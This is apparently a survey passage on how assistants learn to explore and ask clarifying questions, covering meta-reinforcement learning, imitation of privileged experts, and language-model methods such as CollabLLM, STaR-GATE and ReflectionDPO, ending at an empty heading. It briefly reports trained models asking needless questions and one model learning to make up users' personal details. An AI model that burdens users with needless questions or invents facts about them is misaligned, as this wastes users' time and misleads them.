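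DREAM does not count rewards the agent loses while exploring. This suits a robot that can practice in a new kitchen before anyone needs it to cook, but an assistant's questions take up the user's time. If asking about the folder reduced the reward by 9 instead of 1, the assistant would do better to fetch the blue folder immediately. DREAM's exploration policy would still receive the same reward for asking, unless the designer also raised c.

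Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, accounts for such losses after training two policies. One learns to earn as much reward as possible from what the agent already knows, and the other learns to gather information that helps the first do better. First-Explore then tries different numbers of exploration rounds and keeps the number with the highest total reward. If a question counts as one round, First-Explore would ask about the folder once if asking reduced the reward by 1, and not at all if it reduced the reward by 9.

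In the test with the guaranteed option, First-Explore earned 127.7, slightly more than posterior sampling. In the maze, it averaged 0.47, while perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

Its fixed number of rounds is a limitation for an assistant. With the mumbling user, no fixed number of questions earns more than 5, because the right number depends on whether the answers agree. The exploring policy also isn't rewarded for choosing the less burdensome of two questions that give the same information. Norman and Clune warn that the policy could be dangerous outside a simulation, since it does not avoid negative rewards. For example, a robot cook might try out mistakes that hurt someone. They suggest adding a penalty for unsafe actions.

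In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) found that training in stages can help even when the assistant does not have to ask questions. Their assistant watched a simulated agent walk toward one of four goals, then decided whether to open a shortcut for it. Training everything together worked, but first training the assistant to predict the agent's goal or next move made learning faster and more consistent between runs. Predicting moves worked as well as predicting goals, which is useful because recordings of people are rarely labeled with their goals.

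### Recent work on learned beliefs

Newer methods have done more to improve the agent's belief than to address the downsides of exploring. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) replaces VariBAD's approximate belief with one that Bayes' rule can update exactly. A neural network turns each observation into a set of features, and the method assumes that rewards and state changes depend linearly on those features. It had the highest overall performance of the methods compared on two standard sets of simulated robot tasks.

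But the policy receives only the average of the belief, not how uncertain the belief is, because including the uncertainty made training unstable. This could be a serious limitation for an assistant that has to decide whether to ask the user a question. Suppose the assistant's best guess is that the user wants the room at 20 degrees, and the user confirms it. The average is 20 both before and after the answer, so a policy that receives only this number cannot detect whether the assistant has already asked.

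The robot tasks would not reveal such a problem. Liu and colleagues had objected that benchmarks of this kind do not test exploration properly, because an agent can do well by trying different ways of performing the task without ever doing something useful only for the information it provides, such as reading a map.

Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train a belief that depends on states and rewards but not on the agent's own actions. This keeps the belief from becoming tied to one policy, and their agent adapted faster than earlier methods on ten robot manipulation tasks. An assistant that asks questions would need a different design, because it would have no rewards to observe and could not interpret "yes" without knowing what it had asked.

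### Short horizons and narrow training

An assistant can also fail to ask because its training does not count the later benefits of an answer. Zintgraf and colleagues note that the value of exploring depends heavily on how much time the agent has left. Suppose a user wants the same color of folder ten times and never reacts to a wrong one, and asking loses 15 points. Asking once and fetching the right folder every time scores 85, while always fetching blue scores 20.

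If training counts only the reward from the current fetch, asking is never worthwhile, because the question loses 15 and the answer adds only 8. Clearing the assistant's memory after each fetch has the same effect, because the assistant can't use the answer in later fetches. A chatbot may stop asking questions for the same reason if its training scores each reply separately. Norman and Clune suspect a related limitation in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large system trained across many simulated tasks, because its developers reported that it always maximized its reward in the current attempt.

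The choice of training users matters just as much, because it determines the belief the assistant starts with. If 97% of the simulated users want the blue folder, the best policy in training is to fetch blue without asking, which earns 9.4 on average. Because the assistant never asks, it can't detect that real users have different preferences. If they are equally likely to want either color, this policy would earn 0 on average, while asking would earn 9.

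According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), the best policies that memory-based training can produce treat an unfamiliar situation as if the probability of each possibility were known, even if nothing like it occurred in training. The paper changes the training so that agents act differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge, and tests this on simple decision problems. An assistant with this ability might ask an unusual user more questions.

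Adding more training users helps only if they differ in the right ways. Soufi Enavati and colleagues cite evidence that leading methods usually struggled with a new robot task after training on ten or even 45 others. Woodward and colleagues propose training each assistant with a population of partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. They note that their assistant can learn only from kinds of behavior that emerged in training. For example, if no training partner pointed at a fruit, the assistant would not have learned to understand a person who did.

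## Transformers that imitate an expert who already knows the goal

An assistant trained by reinforcement learning has to find good behavior by trial and error, so it can fail to learn to ask a useful question. Imitation avoids this search by training the assistant on the actions of an expert. The designer of a simulation knows each simulated user's goal, so a program can compute the best action for it, and a network can learn to predict that action from what the assistant has seen. The program is a privileged expert, meaning that it is given the hidden goal and so never needs to ask about it.

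Such teachers are much easier to produce than good assistants, because nothing in their problem is hidden. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a peg in a hole. A teacher that knew the positions of the peg and the hole took about eight hours to learn to succeed more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with only a camera on the robot's wrist reached about 10% after more than four days.

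### A belief that nobody programs

The student in this work is usually a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new user only through the history in its input, much as RL² adapts through its memory. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) explains why such a network can act as if it held a belief. When each training sequence comes from a hidden task drawn at random, the predictions that score best on average are the ones Bayes' rule would give. The same reason applies to AssistanceZero's predictions of houses.

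A real network only approximates this ideal. To find out what belief a network has learned, Aswadi and colleagues have it continue the same sequence many times. They gave 32 tosses with five heads to a network trained on coins with every possible bias, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The shares closely followed the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the coin's bias, which has an average of 0.18.

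The belief also depends on how varied the training tasks are. Such networks tend to treat the training tasks as the only possibilities when there are few of them, but behave as if new tasks could occur when there are many. An assistant trained on a handful of simulated users might therefore treat every real user as one of them.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of inference to choose actions. They create each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in four steps:

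1. Draw a task with a hidden goal.
2. Generate a history D of actions and results in that task, for example by acting at random.
3. Pick a state s, independently of the history.
4. Label it with a*, the action that an expert who knows the task would take there.

The network M learns to predict the label by minimizing

L = −Σ log M(a* | s, D_j), summed over j

where D_j is the first j steps of the history. Each label therefore trains the network to act on both short and long histories. In a new task, the history starts empty. The network gives a probability for each action, the agent draws one action from those probabilities, and the result goes into the history.

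This procedure amounts to posterior sampling. Among all training examples with the same history and state, the expert's label is action a with probability

Σ b(θ) π*(a | s, θ), summed over goals

where b is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that history and π* is the expert's policy. The loss is smallest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities. Drawing an action from them has the same effect as drawing a goal from the belief and doing what the expert would do for it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes these as steps that the network carries out implicitly. It never has to store a belief or solve a planning problem, which are the expensive parts of ordinary posterior sampling.

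In a task with several steps, a network that samples each action separately could switch goals along the way. The proof by Lee and colleagues therefore uses a version that also takes its earlier actions in the current attempt as input, so that it keeps pursuing the same goal. Their experiments used the simpler version without this input.

The proof also requires that whoever generated the histories did not know the goal. If the histories came from an actor who knew the goal and always walked toward the right folder, the network would learn to treat a step toward the blue folder as evidence that the user wants blue. In use, its own random step toward the blue folder would then raise the probability it assigns to blue. Javdani and colleagues ignored the robot arm's own path for the same reason.

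DPT explores well even though its training never rewards exploration. On problems with five options and noisy rewards, it matched two standard algorithms designed to explore. In a dark room of 100 cells, where only an unknown goal gives a reward, DPT found new goals faster than the other methods tested. When Lee and colleagues gave it histories of random movement with an average total reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5. Its performance fell only slightly when the labels came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which are not perfect experts.

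### Copying a learner instead of an expert

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places DPT in a broader scheme, in which one algorithm generates the histories and another supplies the actions to imitate. The second algorithm doesn't have to know the goal. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses an ordinary reinforcement learner. Its method, Algorithm Distillation, trains this learner separately on many tasks and saves everything it does, from its first random attempts to its final skilled ones. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it. Since the learner explores early on and improves later, the transformer can predict its actions well only by learning how it improves.

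In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 cells. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door locations, yet the transformer became nearly optimal on mostly new combinations without any change to its weights. It needed a history that covered two to four attempts to do this well.

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network only on experts' histories, and it failed to explore in most of the environments. An expert's history contains no failed attempts, so it can't show what to do after one. DPT avoids this problem by combining the expert's actions with histories that the expert didn't produce.

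Algorithm Distillation can copy exploration, but it will learn to ask questions only if its source asks them. A source that practices with a single user who always wants the blue folder would learn that fetching it immediately earns a reward of 10 and asking first earns 9, so its history would show it learning to stop asking. A better source would be an assistant that constantly meets new users and has already learned to ask them questions.

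### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) studies what happens when a student copies a teacher who sees more than the student does. In the paper's lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one end, but it can see only a short distance. The teacher sees the whole line and walks straight to the goal, going left in half of the examples and right in the other half. The student therefore steps left or right at random until an end comes into view.

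Suppose each end is ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. If it picked a direction and kept going, it would see an end after nine steps. With random steps, it would take 81 on average.

Weihs and colleagues proved that the best possible imitation of a teacher is the average of the teacher's behavior over everything the student cannot see:

π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(s) | o ]

Here s is the full situation and o is the part that the student observes. The difference between the two policies is called the imitation gap. More data only brings the student closer to this average.

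In the two-folder example, the teacher fetches the blue folder in 60% of the training examples and the red one in 40%, and never asks. The student learns to do the same, so it earns 0.4 on average, as posterior sampling does. More of this training data would not teach it to ask.

The student may still be very good at using answers. If the training histories include questions and truthful replies, every reply of "blue" is followed by the label "fetch blue", and the student learns to bring the right folder. If the user mentioned the color without being asked, the student would earn the full 10. This is the reverse of the difficulty in reinforcement learning, where the assistant stops asking because it has not yet learned to use the answers.

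Language models can have a similar problem. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed a teacher model a fact that its student needed. Seeing the fact lowered the teacher's score for 63% of the searches that had helped the student.

The student in the lighthouse example already takes the right kinds of action and only has to stop changing direction. In the folder example, the teacher never takes the action the student needs. The same is true of another example from Weihs and colleagues, with four doors. Three of the doors have rewards of 2, −2 and −2 behind them, in random order. The fourth always gives 1 but needs a code that the agent has to learn. The teacher knows which door has the 2 and never uses the fourth, so the student picks among the other three at random and loses 0.67 on average.

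### Practicing on the student's own failures

Poddar and colleagues found a way to fix the first kind of failure. DPT learns from random histories, which are of little use in large tasks. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches any place where the goal might be, so its history reveals almost nothing. When the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, DPT's success rate was close to zero. Their method, ASTEROID, uses histories that the student produces itself:

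1. Train a first student on the expert's behavior alone.
2. In round k, draw a hidden goal and let the current student make k attempts to reach it.
3. Run the expert with the same goal.
4. Store the student's attempts as the history and the expert's actions as the labels. After repeating this for many goals, retrain the student on all the data so far and begin the next round.

Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors and stays there between attempts. The first student picks a door at random every time, so it needs three attempts on average. In round 1, this student sometimes tries door A and fails. The expert's label is then B in half of these cases and C in the other half, so the next student learns not to return to A. In round 2, some histories include failures at both A and B, and the expert's label for these is always C. The resulting student finds the goal in two attempts on average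 and never needs more than three.

ASTEROID takes its labels from the expert's own route. Once the expert has walked some way toward door B, all the remaining labels lead to B, so the student learns to keep going to the door it has started toward. DAgger, a widely used alternative, instead labels each step of the student's route with what the expert would do there. When the student is partway to door A, these labels point to a different door depending on the hidden goal, and the student learns to choose a new direction at every step, as in the lighthouse. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, DAgger worked even less well than simply copying the expert.

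When a task allows only one attempt, the student acts for the first part and the expert then takes over. This version would suit an assistant better, because users correct assistants in the middle of a task. An expert that knows the goal never needs correcting, so its own behavior contains no examples of how to respond to a correction. If the student starts a task and the user objects, the expert's next actions provide an example.

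### Why the errors don't build up

Using the student's own histories also limits how far its mistakes can accumulate. Let ε be the student's average error per attempt, measured as the distance between its choices and those of posterior sampling on the histories it trained on. If those histories came from another source, one mistake can produce a history unlike any in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. By attempt k, the probability that this has happened is at most (k − 1)ε, so the error in that attempt can reach kε. Over K attempts, the total can reach

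ε (1 + 2 + … + K) = ε K(K + 1) / 2

This assumes that the training histories came from posterior sampling. Random histories differ even more from what the student will encounter. If the student trains on its own histories, they include the results of its mistakes, so its total error is at most εK. With an ε of 0.01 and 40 attempts, the earlier limit is 8.2 and this one is 0.4, when one attempt can earn at most 1.

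Both limits measure how much less the student earns than posterior sampling would. With the folders, a student with no error would still earn 0.4.

### Eleven environments and a blind robot

Poddar and colleagues report that ASTEROID earned about twice as much reward as other methods across eleven environments, given the same number of attempts, and needed up to 100 times less practice than reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube using only touch and a record of its last actions. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time, while plain imitation managed about 48%, partly because the cube was sometimes easy to find.

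In the peg task with the wrist camera, ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that controlled the arm by writing short programs, succeeded about 50% of the time. It succeeded about 65% of the time when nothing was hidden, so it had trouble with handling as well as searching. The comparison is uneven because ASTEROID trained on about 16,000 runs of the expert, while the language model's system used three demonstrations.

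The real robot had to find and lift a cube without cameras or touch sensors. The cube lay within an area of 10 by 2 centimeters, and the robot could detect a miss only when its gripper closed all the way. According to the project's web page, *Real-world Robot Manipulation*, ASTEROID succeeded in six of ten trials and plain imitation in two of ten.

The student's skill depends on how similar new goals are to those in training. In a navigation task where all the training goals lay 0.7 units from the start, it earned 99% of the maximum for new goals at that distance but only 41% for goals 1.0 units away. ASTEROID outperformed reinforcement learning in longer tasks with rare rewards, but reinforcement learning was competitive on small tasks, such as a dark room of 25 cells.

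### Searching without asking

Poddar and colleagues describe their student as learning to explore from an expert that never explores. This is true of one kind of exploration, in which the student tries plausible goals in turn and rules out those that fail. It does not extend to gaining information through an action that no expert would take. Their environments contain almost nothing of the second kind:

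| Task | What is hidden | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room, open-space navigation | Where the goal is | A reward for reaching it |
| Key and door | Where each one is | A reward for reaching it |
| Search of a simulated home | Which place holds the object | Recognizing it on the robot's camera |
| Picking up a cube by touch | Where the cube is | Contact with the cube |
| Picking up a cube on the real robot | Where the cube is | Whether the gripper closes all the way |
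| Maze | The layout and the goal | Seeing the nearby cells while moving |
| Peg and hole | Where each one is | The wrist camera as the arm moves |

In most of these tasks, the student learns about a possible goal by doing what the expert would do if that goal were the right one. The peg task comes closest to being an exception. The arm sweeps across the table until its camera finds the peg. This could be deliberate scanning, but moving toward one possible position after another would produce a similar sweep. Clearer evidence of scanning would be an arm that first rose to get a wider view, because an expert that knew the peg's position would have no reason to do that.

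Adding a light switch next to the starting point of the dark room would show the difference between the two kinds of exploration. The expert already knows the goal, so it would never press the switch, and the student that imitates it wouldn't either, just as an agent using posterior sampling would ignore a building directory.

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student cannot reduce its uncertainty if the hidden information is available only through actions the expert does not take. They suggest training a second policy on top of the student to find such actions, but they have not tested this.

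The student is still useful when a wrong attempt does little harm and its result is visible. Both conditions hold when a gripper closes on empty air, but they often don't when an assistant makes a mistake.

### Teachers with the same view

The most direct remedy is a teacher that sees only what the student sees. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) compared teachers in a maze where the student could see only the cells around it. A student that copied a teacher who could see the whole maze never learned to look for the goal. When the teacher had the same limited view as the student, the student quickly reached the best possible score. In a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse, Weihs and colleagues likewise found that students learned most from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

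Such a teacher has to solve the hard problem that imitation was supposed to avoid. For small tasks, a planner such as SARSOP could solve it. For larger ones, the teacher could be a person who helps others without knowing their goals in advance, like the builders in the *MDC-R* conversations.

### Adding a reward

Another remedy combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Doing one after the other can make things worse. In the example with four doors, a student that has already learned to pick among three of them would have to unlearn this and then enter the fourth door's code by chance. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, instead decides in each situation how much to rely on the teacher:

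L = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w depends on how well a second network predicts the teacher's action from what the student observes. The weight is close to 1 where the prediction is good and falls toward 0 where the prediction is poor.

With the folders, nobody can reliably predict the teacher's first action without knowing the color, so rewards have more influence over the student's first action. After a truthful answer, the prediction is perfect and the student copies the teacher. This should make it much easier for the student to discover the question. Imitation teaches the student to use answers, and once it can, asking earns 9. The designer still has to choose how fast the weight on imitation falls, because if the teacher has too much influence over the first step, the student won't ask.

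In thirteen tasks, ADVISOR generally did better than imitation, reinforcement learning or simpler combinations of the two. But its reinforcement learning part still has to find good actions by trial and error. Poddar and colleagues found that ADVISOR did very badly on some of their longer tasks.

Grislain and colleagues use a simpler reward for self-driving cars. A car should slow down in fog, but it will not learn this by imitating people who drove in clear weather. The researchers limited what a simulated car could see and trained it to imitate human drivers, with a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The penalty reduced the failures of pure imitation, and the researchers did not have to describe good driving in full.

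### Putting a price on exploration

A third approach needs no reward signal during training. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, use the expert's behavior as evidence of what is worth achieving instead of copying the actions. Their example is a version of the tiger problem. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If listening always reveals the tiger's location and rewards are not discounted, a student that copies the expert opens a door at random and averages −45, while one that listens first gets 9.

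The method first infers a probability distribution over rewards that would explain the expert's choices. The designer then adds an estimated penalty for exploratory actions such as listening. Finally, reinforcement learning in a simulator trains a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the inferred rewards.

Vuorio and colleagues argue that the second stage is unavoidable because, if an expert never listens, nobody can tell from its behavior whether listening carries a small penalty, a large penalty or a danger. The designer's estimate of the value of listening also strongly affects what the agent does. When they made listening as rewarding as finding the gold, the agent listened forever. As they reduced its value, the agent listened less and found the gold less often. In a larger grid, any value in a middle range produced about the right amount of exploration.

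These experiments gave the agent the exact rule for updating its belief and a list of the actions it could use to explore. For an assistant, the list would be the questions it may ask, and the designer would have to set a penalty for each one by estimating how much it bothers the user. In the folder example with a truthful user, a rough estimate is enough, because asking once is the best choice for any penalty between 0 and 8. With the user who mumbles, the penalty also determines how many times the assistant should repeat the question.

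## Language models trained on how the conversation turns out

Developers usually train chatbots by having people rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply, then making replies like the preferred ones more likely. Raters don't see the better answer that a clarifying question would lead to, so the question looks like a delay compared with an immediate answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why chatbots tend to pick one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer it. They did not test this explanation on human raters, but Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite earlier research that linked preference training to fewer follow-up questions.

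Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the request for a folder, either fetching the blue one or asking "blue or red?" The 60 who want blue will prefer the first, since it finishes the task. Showing the raters the rest of the conversation would not change the majority, because those 60 would get the blue folder either way and the question would lower their reward by 1. The question would raise the reward of the other 40 by 19, from −10 to 9, but a majority vote does not measure the size of a gain. A useful training signal therefore has to include what happens after the user answers the question, and average the results over users who want different things.

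### Scoring a question by the answers that follow

Zhang and colleagues start from factual questions for which people had collected several acceptable answers, often because the question has more than one meaning. For each answer, the program simulates a user who wants that answer. To score a candidate clarifying question, it generates a reply from each user that fits the answer they want, then has a second model answer the original question. The score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored by the share of users it satisfies immediately, and is preferred when it ties with a clarifying question.

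In the folder example, asking the question would score 100% and fetching the blue folder 60%. The researchers use such scores to pair better replies with worse ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

They tested three small language models on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. GPT-4 played the users in the test, and a different model played them in training. The F1 scores below are high only if a model finds most of the answers users wanted and gives few wrong ones.

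| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ratings in the third row came from a model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They helped much less than the outcomes did, and with Llama 3 they made the questions slightly worse. This shows that such ratings are poor at telling a good question from a bad one. Every candidate in that comparison was a question, so the result doesn't show that the ratings favor answers over questions.

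Some of the improvement may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. On questions that human annotators had labeled unambiguous, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked a question first, and resolving an ambiguity can't explain that gain. The simulated user knows the right answer, and its replies can hint at it even though the program discards any that contain it. A real person looking up a fact wouldn't know the answer and so couldn't give such hints.

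Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. These labels are an imperfect standard, because a model shouldn't ask about an ambiguity if it can't use the answer. Still, the training appears to have improved the models' questions more than their decisions about when to ask.

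Only the tie rule discourages questions in this method. If 97% of users wanted the blue folder, asking would still score higher, 100% to 97%, even though it earns 9 and fetching blue earns 9.4. The method also allows only one question, which is not enough for the mumbling user.

### Rewarding a simulated conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. To score a reply m, they let a language model play a user with a known goal θ and simulate how the conversation continues:

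score(m) = E[ R(conversation so far, m, simulated future; θ) ]

The reward R is the sum of a score for how well the final result meets the goal, a penalty for length, and another language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. The simulation runs for at most a few turns.

One of their examples is a request for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model asked about such choices first. The original reply got a higher rating for helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the original reply's code was wrong and the trained model's reply contained no code yet. The questions scored clearly higher only when the score included simulated future turns, especially when it covered two or three.

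Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with the original model and with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask. GPT-4o mini played the user:

| | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the article the user wanted | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

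Conversations with the trained model were also shorter. The model improved most in interactivity, where its score for document editing rose from 46 to 92, but interactivity was part of the reward. Like a bonus for information, rewarding interactivity directly can encourage questions that change nothing.

The voting problem can also return here, because each score reflects one simulated user's goal and DPO uses only the order of the scores. In 60% of the pairs, the user would want blue, so fetching blue would score 10 and asking would score 9. The assistant would therefore learn to guess blue instead of asking. PPO, which Wu and colleagues also tried, uses the scores themselves and would favor asking. In their tests, PPO did better than DPO on documents and code but worse on math.

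To test whether the model trained on coding would also ask clarifying questions on a new task, the researchers gave it ambiguous and unambiguous questions about passages of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10% for the original. Training made it more willing to ask in general and somewhat better at telling when to ask.

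The study with real users is stronger evidence that the questions help. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction on average and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. They took 15.6% less time than those who used the version prompted to ask questions, which one participant said asked the same things "over and over". The trained model also sometimes asked people to repeat themselves.

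### Questions that make a good answer more likely

STaR-GATE needs a good answer in advance. Andukuri and colleagues had GPT-4 write one for each combination of an everyday request and a fictional person, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. A smaller model, which knows nothing about the person, then holds ten short conversations with another model that plays them. The program keeps the conversation with the highest value of

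log p(good answer | request, conversation)

where p is the probability that the smaller model assigned before any training. It trains the model on the questions in that conversation and on the model's own final reply, then repeats the process.

If the probabilities are accurate, the average increase in this score is the information gained about the right answer, so a question about the color of the user's house would gain nothing, as in information-directed sampling. But the score leaves out how much a wrong answer would harm the user and how much the question would burden them.

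After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions account for only part of this improvement. When the trained model asked the questions and the original model wrote the final answers, the original model won at most 57% of comparisons, falling to 50% after the third round. Apparently the trained model also had to learn to use what people told it. A version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A version trained on GPT-4's answers did no better than the original because it learned to make up personal details. This is another case of the imitation gap, because GPT-4 could see the person's description and the model being trained could not.

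Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their check of the final answers with a similar score, based on the probability of the right answer. This lowered F1 from 32.8 to 27.2 for Llama 2 and from 33.9 to 31.5 for Gemma.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards questions when the user's reply brings a fixed model closer to the right answer. In one of its examples, a user asks for a figure from a financial table that covers two years. A model that was only prompted to clarify asked for "more context", received the same request in other words, and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

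### A household assistant with a teacher that never asks

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that have to ask questions in the middle of a long task. ADAPT is a text simulation of a home where the assistant prepares one of eight breakfasts for one of 16 fictional people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as dairy-free milk or cereal in the bowl before the milk, and an average of 5.5 apply to any given meal. A language model answers the assistant's questions, and small programs check which preferences the meal satisfied.

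Their training method, ReflectionDPO, uses a teacher that has read the person's preferences. The student works through a task, and at each step the teacher shows what it would do instead. The teacher never asks questions, so the student has to come up with them. Suppose the student is about to serve plain cereal and the teacher would add almonds. Given a prompt with both actions, the student writes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's choice, such as which toppings the user likes.

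The student almost always produces a question, even if it isn't missing any information. The program therefore measures

Δ = P(teacher's action | history, question) − P(teacher's action | history)

using the student's own probabilities, and chooses a training target as follows:

- If the student already considered the teacher's action more likely than its own, the target is the teacher's action.
- Otherwise, if Δ is above a threshold, the target is the question.
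- If Δ is too small but the student considered the teacher's action nearly as likely as its own, the target is the teacher's action.
- In all other cases, the program discards the example.

DPO then trains the student to prefer the target over its original response. About 37% of the targets were questions. As written, the formula adds only the question to the history, not the user's reply, so a question might pass just because it mentions almonds.

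All the assistants below used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with people who had not appeared in training:

| | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher, no added questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Version of STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| ReflectionDPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
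| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

Copying the teacher was worse than never asking, as with the folders. Adding the student's own questions more than doubled the share of preferences satisfied.

A version of STaR-GATE that imitated the most successful third of the student's own attempts did no better than the untrained model. Those attempts contained few questions to imitate. ReflectionDPO can add a question at a step where the student would never have asked one.

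But Patel and colleagues did not penalize questions, and they acknowledge that ReflectionDPO asks more than it needs to. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method estimates the value of each question before asking it. They report satisfying 56% to 59% of the preferences with about a fifth as many questions.

### Credit across repeated attempts

All of these methods count reward only until the end of a conversation or task. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind RL² to language models and count reward across several attempts. The model plays the same game three times, with the record of earlier attempts in its input. Its reward is the number of successful attempts, so a failed first attempt can still increase the total if it reveals something useful for the next two.

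They trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and tested them on two others: finding the way through a maze, and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden code from feedback on each guess. The comparison model trained on the same games but received a reward for each attempt separately. The success rates on the third attempt were:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
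|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Rewarded for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Rewarded across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the model visited after it had failed:

| | Second attempt, after one failure | Third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Rewarded for single attempts | 4.11 | 1.27 |
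| Rewarded across three attempts | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of training made the model less likely to repeat a failed route. Most of this change came with ordinary training on single attempts, and rewarding all three attempts together added only about half a state to the second attempt. The difference in success on Mastermind is much larger, so training across attempts may have improved how the model uses what it has learned more than how widely it explores. The counts are hard to compare exactly because each row includes only the games that its model had failed.

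These games have no human user, and the model learns mostly by trying to win, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would ask a question. But the same reward could help an assistant that talks with one person repeatedly, because a question in the first conversation would get credit for better help in later ones.

### The simulated user and the price of a question

Crediting a response for its later effects takes a lot of computation because it requires simulating future turns. Wu and colleagues found that looking further ahead generally improved the results, but recommended two turns to limit the added computation. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because longer records would not fit in the model's input. A question asked at the start of a software project may prove useful only when the client runs the finished program, long after a two-turn simulation would have ended.

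Within that limit, a question earns credit only if the simulated user answers it usefully. STaR-GATE's 72% fell to 65% when a different model played the users in the test, and to 62% at best with a third. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* that language models playing users tend to invent preferences and reveal more than the question called for. Training with such a user could reward vague questions. If "Anything else I should know?" always produces the missing detail, the assistant doesn't need to work out what is missing. To avoid this in their own tests, Dutta and colleagues limit the simulated user to a fixed list of preferences. If a question concerns nothing on the list, the user tells the assistant to use its best judgment.

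The simulated user's patience matters too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that methods of this kind typically assume questions burden every user equally. Suppose an assistant learns to ask about the folder because asking lowers the reward by only 1 in training. It will also ask a user in a hurry, for whom asking lowers the reward by 9 and guessing would be better. An assistant trained on hurried users would make the opposite mistake and guess when a patient user would have been happy to answer. CollabLLM bases its penalty on length, which reflects the effort of reading and typing but not how hard a question is to answer. It also caps the penalty at 1, so further questions add no penalty once a conversation is long enough to reach the cap.

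### Do current assistants ask?

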